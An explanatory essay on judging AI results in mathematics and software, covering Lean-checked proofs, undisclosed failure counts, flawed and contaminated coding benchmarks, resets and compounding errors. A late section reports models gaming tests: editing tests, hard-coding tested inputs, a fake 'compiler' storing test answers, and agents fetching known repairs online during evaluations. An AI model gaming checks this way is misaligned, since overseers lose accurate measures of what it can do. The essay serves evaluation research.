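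AI agents completed two projects on this scale within two months in 2026. In September, Anthropic's Claude turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. Dozens of agents did the work under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

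By August, a team led from Tsinghua University had used AI to formalise four important theorems from the classification in about 994,000 lines, but Zhou Yuan, one of the researchers, said a complete version was still a very long way off. The startup Axiom Math released a complete version on 26 October. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines. Mathlib, the library Lean's users had built over years, had about 2.2 million lines that May.

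The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed about 100,000 lines of code per page, compared with 2,900 for the classification. The likely reason, as the participant in the 2024 chat had suggested, is that the Fermat proof relies on a great deal of earlier theory, while the arguments in the classification are more elementary but extremely long.

Translating a proof in this much detail also tests the original. Most of the errors that Axiom's project exposed in the published classification were minor, though the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), counts 34 major ones. The most serious was a false claim in a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Axiom repaired the gap with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who have worked on the classification for decades, by proving a new theorem based on Solomon's work from 1976. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification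 of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, present this as an alternative route to the same theorem, so the classification stands. Still, expert readers missed the false claim and it survived for 40 years, so human verifiers are imperfect too.

Lean's kernel has checked every step in the 43.1 million lines, so to trust the result, people need to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general family. Lean would catch some mistakes there too, such as a group missing from the list, because the theorem would then be false and no proof would pass. A definition that is too broad is more dangerous, because if one of the families were defined so loosely that it included every simple group, the theorem would be trivial and Lean would accept it.

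## Unsolved mathematical problems and the attempts behind each result

A company can give a model thousands of unsolved problems and publish the proofs that worked without disclosing the failures. Lean or an expert reader can confirm that a published proof is right, but checking proofs won't show how often the model failed. In an olympiad, by contrast, everyone knows which six problems an AI system tried.

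Suppose two companies each announce ten solved problems. One tried 12 problems once each, and the other tried 500 problems 20 times each. Their theorems are equally true, but a mathematician with a problem to solve has far more reason to consult the first company's model. To tell the two cases apart, readers need to know how many problems each company tried, how many attempts it made at each, and who or what picked out the correct proofs.

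The First Proof challenge of February 2026 set ten research-level questions in advance, whereas most announcements of solved problems have not been based on a fixed list. AI models solved over half of the ten with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) confirms that the company ran its model on all ten.

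### 4,000 problems and 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Four days after the release, 42% had a complete Lean certificate, meaning a formal proof that Lean accepts. The yield depends on which of these counts as a success:

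| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or some progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 3.9% |

OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs. In November the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, estimated in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of papers had checkable proof code.

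The yield also depends on the list of problems. If OpenAI had added 4,000 problems that the model could not solve, the yield would have halved from 9.3% with the same theorems proved. Leech and colleagues compare the 9.3% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the comparison is weak evidence about the model unless the lists were equally hard. The successes were not confined to obscure questions, and include 90 (18%) of the top 500 open problems in one AI-generated ranking.

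OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level. The 17 withdrawn or repaired manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. The final share may well be higher, because mathematicians had read only a small part of the manuscripts in those four days.

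Because the papers build on one another, a mistake in one can invalidate several. For example, one 62-page manuscript answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and neither had been confirmed by 10 October.

A complete Lean proof rules out sign errors, but the formal statement it proves may still mistranslate the original problem. By 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems. Some are quick to check. For example, one of the most important results, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, takes nine lines to state and uses the definition of the function already in Lean's main library.

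### What one prompt can contain

OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If every problem had received exactly one attempt, 9.3% would be the model's pass@1 on this list. A second attempt at every problem would then bring the share solved to between 9.3%, if it solved nothing new, and 17.7%, if all the problems were equally hard for the model.

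However, one of these attempts can be far longer than one of AlphaCode's programs. The average result used as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between 1 and 20 million tokens, at a cost of $100 to $1,000. That is as long as roughly 1,300 to 26,000 AlphaCode programs at their maximum length of 768 tokens. It gives a model room to try a lemma, find a counterexample, and start again many times before it writes the final proof.

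Outsiders can see little of this search. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. The day after the release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that nobody could tell whether the model had written each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or had worked through repeated rounds. He also wrote, in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), that "we know nothing about the failure rate". This goes too far, because the number of problems tried gives a failure rate of about 91% per problem. But that rate doesn't show how many approaches the model abandoned within each attempt.

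Some results were much more expensive than the three-hour average suggests. The result on the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computation. A month earlier, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, had taken 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

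OpenAI's average covers only results, so it leaves out the cost of failures. If each of the 4,000 problems took as much computation as an average success, the cost per result would be that of nearly 11 attempts, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000. That is still cheap for an open problem. Earlier models may also have failed on some of these problems, since OpenAI tests its models on open problems while developing them.

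### The ten results of August

In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an early version of its model Astra. They included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a long-standing claim about groups. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. People then used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model wrote a Lean certificate for each. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, the Lean files list 12 main statements, so a reader can check the translation into Lean without reading 249 pages of mathematics.

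OpenAI called the ten "a selection" and did not say how many problems it had tried. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on an unconfirmed rumour that the number was about 500, which would make the yield 2%. If the rumour is right and each failure cost as much as a success, the whole search cost about $100,000, not $2,000.

Knowing how many problems OpenAI tried in August would also help explain the jump from ten results that month to 372 in October. If it tried 500, the yield was 2%, and the same yield on October's 4,000 problems would have produced only 80 results. In that case the model must have improved a great deal, unless the October problems were easier. If it tried only 100, the yield was already 10%, and trying more problems would account for the whole increase.

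### Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and a public website tracks which are still open. They have become a common test for AI systems, partly because the website provides a ready-made list to score them against. But the website may list a problem as open only because nobody has told its editors about a solution. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. The model had found existing solutions in the literature, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Lean can't prevent this kind of mistake because it doesn't check whether a proof is new.

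According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Problem 728 was the first that mathematicians recognised as solved autonomously by AI with no earlier solution in the literature. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument, which Harmonic's prover Aristotle formalised in Lean, and Kevin Barreto announced a proof on 4 January 2026. On 6 January, after a further answer from GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle produced another formal proof, and Boris Alexeev then ran Aristotle again to simplify it. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle supplied the mathematics, but people chose the problem and decided when to try again.

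*LeanMarathon* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind said its agent Aletheia had solved four Erdős problems autonomously in December 2025. The denominator is public in this case, because *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026) describes a search through 700 problems marked as open, which makes the yield about 0.6%. The search also found existing solutions to eight other problems. Feng and colleagues suspected that many of these problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them rather than because they were hard.

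That does not apply to the unit-distance conjecture, which OpenAI's model disproved in May 2026. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians had worked on it for 80 years. OpenAI said only that it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems". Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI asked Timothy Gowers, Will Sawin and other mathematicians to check the proof before the announcement.

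In the same month, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine open Erdős problems with proofs in Lean. According to *Eureka* (2026), a much simpler system that alternated between a model writing Lean code and Lean checking it solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest. *Eureka* also describes a public service in which an open model writes proofs and revises them in response to Lean's errors. The service spends 86% of its running time generating text and 9% on Lean's checks, so checking adds little to the time each attempt takes.

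### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A search can make faster progress if its verifier shows which failures came closest. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023, uses a score for this purpose:

1. People write a program that scores any candidate, and a simple first candidate to start from.
2. A language model reads a few of the best programs so far and writes a new one.
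3. A computer runs the new program, rejects it if it crashes or breaks the rules, and otherwise scores its output.
4. The best programs go into a pool that supplies the examples for later prompts.

One of FunSearch's tasks was the cap set problem, where the aim is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three in a line. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest set previously known had 496. People wrote most of the program, and the model wrote only the rule that decides which point to consider next. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, but only four of 140 runs reached it. The low success rate hardly matters here, because a computer can check every triple of points in the set.

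AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can rewrite whole programs instead of one short function, and it needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Google DeepMind also tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

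For this method to work, a computer must be able to score any candidate quickly, and the score must measure the quantity to be improved. The score must also reward partial progress. A set of 480 valid points is better than one of 450, and the next prompt can build on it. If the scorer reported only whether a program had beaten 496, the search would get no guidance until it succeeded. The scorer must also check the rules exactly, because one that counted points but overlooked some of the lines would steer the search towards invalid sets.

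Even a perfect scorer cannot settle every problem. The set of 512 points proves that the maximum is at least 512, but ruling out a set of 513 takes a proof about every possible set, which a score cannot provide. In the October release, only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues. Most of the others proved or disproved a general statement, which takes Lean or an expert reader to check. A scoring program probably could not have checked some of the counterexamples either, since a counterexample can be an infinite object.

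### What a low yield weakens

If Lean has checked a proof and the formal statement matches the original problem, the result holds no matter how many other problems the model failed to solve.

For proofs without a certificate, the number of failures affects how far readers should trust the successes. Suppose a model writes proofs for 4,000 problems and 300 are right. Reviewers accept all of those and 1% of the wrong ones. Then 37 wrong proofs get through, and 89% of the accepted proofs are right. If the model had needed 40,000 problems to produce the same 300 right proofs, 397 wrong ones would get through, and only 43% of the accepted proofs would be right. (A model that admits when it has failed writes fewer wrong proofs, which makes the problem smaller.)

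A low solve rate most weakens claims that a model is dependable. If a research group has five open problems like those on OpenAI's list, and the model has a 9.3% chance of solving each, it has about a 39% chance of solving at least one, which may well justify the cost. Its chance of solving all five is about seven in a million, so a project that needs every answer can't rely on the model.

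## Weak tests and leaked answers

Most software has no machine-checked proof of correctness, such as one written in Lean, so researchers score programs with tests. Flaws in those tests can raise or lower a model's score even when the model hasn't changed.

While building AlphaCode in 2022, Li and colleagues checked how reliable existing tests were. From each dataset, they took 50 problems for which one of their smaller models had written a program that passed the tests, and read one such program per problem. The programs were wrong for 60% of the problems from APPS, a large collection of programming problems, 30% of those from HumanEval, and 62% of those from the first version of their own dataset, CodeContests.

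They then made more tests by altering existing inputs, such as by swapping characters or changing numbers slightly. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. This raised the average from about 12 tests per problem to 204. They also dropped evaluation problems that still had too few tests. Of 50 passing programs, only two (4%) were now wrong, and another 21 (42%) were right but too slow for a real contest.

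These rates also depend on the number of attempts, since more attempts make it more likely that some wrong program passes. The model made 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem and a million at each CodeContests problem.

### Which way each flaw moves the score

| Flaw | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests miss errors | The tests try only text passwords, so a program that fails on a numeric one passes | Raises it |
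| Tests reject correct work | A test demands a function name that the task never mentions | Lowers it |
| The answer key tells the system when to stop | The model revises its answer only if the answer is wrong | Raises it |
| The model saw the solutions in training | It recalls the original repair | Raises it |
| The solutions are within reach during the test | It finds the repair online | Raises it |

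Tests that reject some correct solutions and accept some wrong ones can still produce an accurate overall score. Suppose a model correctly solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the tests reject ten of those solutions but accept ten wrong ones. The score is 60%, which matches the model's true success rate, but one in six of the accepted solutions is wrong.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

SWE-bench, the set of real bugs used in *Large Language Monkeys*, has had the most thorough audits. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives a bug report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the system is not shown. Some of these failed before the original repair and passed after it, and older ones check whether the patch has broken anything else.

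Developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check one particular repair, so the tests may demand details that the bug report leaves out. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. One test required the exact wording of a warning that developers had agreed on in a discussion the AI system could not read. An objection from one of a task's three reviewers was enough to discard it, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks. It chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase did not come only from dropping hard tasks.

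The screening missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution. In one case they imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name absent from the bug report, so many valid repairs failed immediately.
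- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task had not asked for. One original repair had fixed three bugs, but the task described only one of them.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were ones a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no system could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the models' remaining shortfall may have come from flaws in the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier judged the benchmark's error rate to be relatively low.

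OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes its public part as 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best score on that part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 27.4% of the tasks broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

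Most of these flaws, which include overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, lower scores. But in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers judged the main problem to be incomplete tests, which let unfinished work pass. An honest solution should fail the other flawed tasks, which make up about 25% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 75%. The best models score above 80%, so they must be passing some of them, by guessing the unstated requirements or knowing the original repair.

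### Tests that accept wrong repairs

Strict tests can still miss errors. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote tests for lines of code that the old tests never ran. It also wrote subtly wrong repairs that still passed, then added tests to catch them. Thirty leading systems had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 19.8% of them. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

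One task was to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", so 25 patches passed even though they would fail with a password stored as a number.

The 19.8% may be too high, because a new test can also reject a valid patch that differs from the developers' own. Yu, Cao and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewriting tests tied too closely to the original patch, but they relied on language models to judge which alternatives were equivalent. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting how many valid patches a new set of tests still accepts, as well as how many faulty ones it catches. It cites a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which differed in their code from the developers' version.

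This problem predates language models. Wu and colleagues describe earlier repair programs that generated huge numbers of patches and kept those that passed the tests. For the bugs in one study, wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Widening the search could reduce the number of correct repairs, because the programs stopped at an early patch that passed.

### What maintainers would merge

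A patch can fix a bug and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, who look after the code and decide which changes go in. METR (March 2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, studied how often maintainers would accept AI-written patches. It recruited four active maintainers from projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest.

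The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and most had passed its tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted it or requested changes, as in their normal work, but ignored whether it came with new tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers disagree about style and standards, so even good work often fails a single review. To allow for this, METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. The maintainers' acceptance rate for AI patches was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score after the adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. Even with the adjustment, roughly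 half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Many of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, while others left the bug unfixed or broke other code. The 24-point gap is therefore not comparable with the 19.8% of patches rejected by the SWE-ABS tests, which only check what the code does. However, scores were still roughly halved when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

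METR also estimated how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes using test results and about 8 minutes using the maintainers' judgments. The exact figures are uncertain because few of the benchmark's tasks are very short or very long.

METR does not present the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model submitted one patch and got no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and better prompting might fix many of the style complaints. The study used one agent setup and three projects. The maintainers could not use the automatic checks they would normally run, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. Maintainers' acceptance rates also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference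 was not statistically significant among models that were the best available when released.

The newest model in the study is more than a year old. METR thought the gap might help explain its earlier finding that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers in early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported that newer models appeared to speed developers up.

The study's findings are compatible with OpenAI's audit of overly strict tests, though they seem to conflict. The maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. OpenAI examined the tasks that were hardest for o3 and asked whether the tests could reject a valid patch. METR checked whether the tests had actually done so, in a small sample that was not random.

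### Solutions seen in training

SWE-bench's bugs and their fixes are public, so they can easily end up in a model's training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task in SWE-bench Verified, trying different prompts over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix exactly from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a fix along with a comment from the code, word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a fix from the task's ID alone.

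Other evidence comes from asking a model where a bug is. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) cites an experiment in which o3 named the faulty file 76% of the time from the bug report alone, without seeing the project's file structure. Some reports contain clues to the location, so not all of the correct answers come from memory.

Exposure to test material, which researchers call contamination, can also help a model pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced the setting. A model without that memory could have written a good repair and failed. OpenAI concluded that rising scores on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training.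 However, OpenAI did not measure how much this exposure raised scores, and a model's ability to recall a repair when prompted does not prove that it relied on that memory during the test.

### Solutions found during the test

A model that has never seen a bug's repair may still be able to look it up during the test. SWE-bench's test environments originally included the project's change history from after the bug was reported, which contained the repair. After the leak came to light in 2025, the benchmark's maintainers removed the later history, and they made further fixes in early 2026. Epoch AI takes the same precaution in its own tests and also blocks internet access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

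Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured the effect on newer models for Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools. Jain's team had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro tasks. It classed 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved the known repair instead of working it out, mostly from the public web. The team then removed the project history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the benchmark again:

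| Model | Ordinary environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Stronger models were apparently better at finding the answers, though Jain saw smaller losses for OpenAI's models. In one case, a model could not reproduce a bug because the installed program was a newer version. It inferred that someone had already fixed the bug, then searched for the fix.

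Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%, with about 55 percentage points coming from tasks where it retrieved the repair. In a sealed environment its score fell by only 14 points, to 73.0%. If the two runs are otherwise comparable, the model could solve about three-quarters of the tasks with retrieved repairs without the answer. Looking up a repair is therefore poor evidence that a model could not have written it. The sealed score is also just below the 75% that OpenAI's audit suggests as a limit for honest solutions, which may be a coincidence.

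Searching the web for an existing fix is good practice in ordinary programming. It makes a model's score misleading only if readers take the score as a measure of how well the model repairs bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

### Using the answer key to decide when to stop

Answers can also leak through the way researchers run an experiment. In self-correction, a model reviews its own answer and may revise it. Early studies reported large gains, but in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that some of these studies had used the answer key to stop revision as soon as the model was right. Revision could then correct wrong answers but could not change right answers to wrong ones.

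Huang and colleagues ran the procedure both ways, with up to two rounds of review:

| Model and test | First answer | Stopped by the answer key | Without the key, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |

Guessing could produce most of the gain on the common-sense questions, which each have five options. A program that picked one of the remaining options at random whenever its answer was marked wrong, up to twice per question, would correct half of the errors and raise the score from 75.8% to 87.9%.

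Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that shows why the key matters so much. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and h the share of right answers that it spoils:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah

With the answer key, a review never spoils a right answer (h = 0), so accuracy cannot fall. Without the key, a strong model can lose more than a weak one because it starts with more right answers. If a review corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 12.5 percentage points, but one that starts at 90% loses 1.5.

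Newer results are mixed. Zhang tested 29 open models without giving them the answer key. Reviewing their own answers lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on a reading test, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Some models improved greatly. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% in mathematics, even though it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its starting score is low for that model, so the second attempt may partly have made up for a poor first prompt, a problem Huang and colleagues had found earlier. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains both with and without outside information, but steadier ones with it.

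*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found the clearest gains where a model can check an answer for itself. One task was to set variables to true or false so that a list of conditions holds, which is hard to do but easy to check. On this task, all five models tested improved when they reviewed their answers, with DeepSeek V3.1 rising from 78.6% to 92.7%, and they almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The title of the 2023 paper is therefore too sweeping for current models, but the paper's objection to using the answer key still holds.

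### Passing the tests without doing the task

The earlier formula for precision assumed a fixed f, the share of wrong candidates that a verifier accepts. That assumption suits a model whose mistakes are unrelated to the tests. A model that can see the tests may write code aimed at passing them rather than solving the problem, which raises f. Researchers call this behavior reward hacking.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models exploit tests by giving them programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. For example, a task might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The models were told to follow the written task, so any program that passed had broken the instructions. With one altered test per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of a set of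 shorter programming problems. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that returned special answers for the tested inputs.

These rates do not measure how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks, which it can pass honestly. The models could also read and edit the tests, which SWE-bench normally hides. When the researchers hid them, cheating fell to almost zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks. On one set of shorter problems, telling GPT-5 to stop and report a faulty test also cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

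Hidden tests also expose code that passes only the visible ones. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden ones checked features in combination. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones, especially agents using weaker models. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Letting an agent keep searching for improvements did not reliably close the gap.

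*SpecBench* counts the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too harsh, because features that work separately may fail together through ordinary bugs. But some cases were plainly not accidents. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the test inputs instead of translating code.

Cheating seems much rarer when tasks can be solved honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. The models took them in 0% to 13.9% of cases. Simple changes to the environment removed 88% of the cheating without reducing the number of tasks completed. However, models that had almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

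## Tasks where a failed attempt cannot be undone

When Lean rejects a proof or a test rejects a program, the system discards the attempt and tries again from the same starting point. An agent that has refunded the wrong customer or deleted the wrong files may be unable to do this. A **reset** returns the world to its state before an attempt, so a failure wastes only time and money. It is easy to overlook how much results from repeated sampling depend on resets, because resets take no extra work in mathematics and most programming exercises.

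### What a reset is worth

Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability s, ends in ruin with probability r, and otherwise fails harmlessly. Ruin is a failure that rules out any further attempt. Harmless failures leave everything as it was, so with unlimited attempts the outcome depends only on whether success or ruin comes first:

chance of eventual success = s / (s + r)

Limiting the system to k attempts multiplies this by 1 − (1 − s − r)^k. The table shows the results for a system that succeeds on 5% of its attempts.

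| Attempts allowed | Every failure can be undone | 1% of attempts end in ruin | 5% of attempts end in ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 38% | 33% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 83% | 50% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 83% | 50% |

Suppose a system has a 5% chance of success and a 1% chance of ruin on each attempt. The risk of ruin hardly matters over ten attempts, but over a hundred it makes the system fail about one task in six. For a 99% chance of eventual success, each attempt must be 99 times as likely to succeed as to cause ruin. Extra caution does not help if it lowers both probabilities in the same proportion. A partly reliable reset still helps a lot. If 5% of attempts would end in ruin but a backup rescues nine out of ten of those, the risk of ruin falls to 0.5% per attempt and the chance of eventual success rises from 50% to 91%.

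The formula has the same form as the one for an imperfect verifier's precision. A wrong answer that passes the check becomes a kind of ruin once somebody acts on it and cannot undo the action.

### Errors over a long task

If an agent has to get 100 steps right and succeeds at each 99% of the time, it completes the whole task 37% of the time. If a check catches 95% of errors and the agent can redo any step that fails it, only about one step in 2,000 goes wrong unnoticed, and the agent completes the task 95% of the time. The success rate still falls as tasks get longer, but more slowly. Over 1,000 steps, it is 60% with the check and 0.004% without it. If the agent cannot redo a step, catching the error does not save the task, and the success rate for 100 steps is 37% again.

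Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same arithmetic to argue against language models in general. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time, each based on the text so far. In the lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) argued that if each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, and called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In posts reproduced in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training can reduce e but argued that it cannot eliminate the problem. LeCun was still making the argument at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land.

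If the error rate e is 1% per token, half of all answers would contain an error after about 70 tokens, or a few sentences. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

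One reply is that most tokens carry little risk of a serious error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, and argues that serious errors happen mainly at those tokens. If only 90 tokens in 1,000 carry a 1% risk and the rest carry none, the answer is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried that risk. But if the share stays at 9%, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is almost certain to contain an error. The argument therefore requires the share to shrink as texts get longer, which the paper hypothesizes but does not measure.

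A stronger objection is that a model that reasons in writing can propose a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the chance of a wrong final answer can fall as the text gets longer. A commenter on an early reply, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, makes this point. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes the argument that errors compound, but its measure of error assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake.

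The same discussion contains a better argument for LeCun's side. Models learn from text written by people, so after a model makes a mistake, it is continuing from text unlike what it learned from. If it wrongly writes that the queen has been captured in a chess game, it will continue as if that were true and make more mistakes. If this is right, the error rate should rise as a task goes on.

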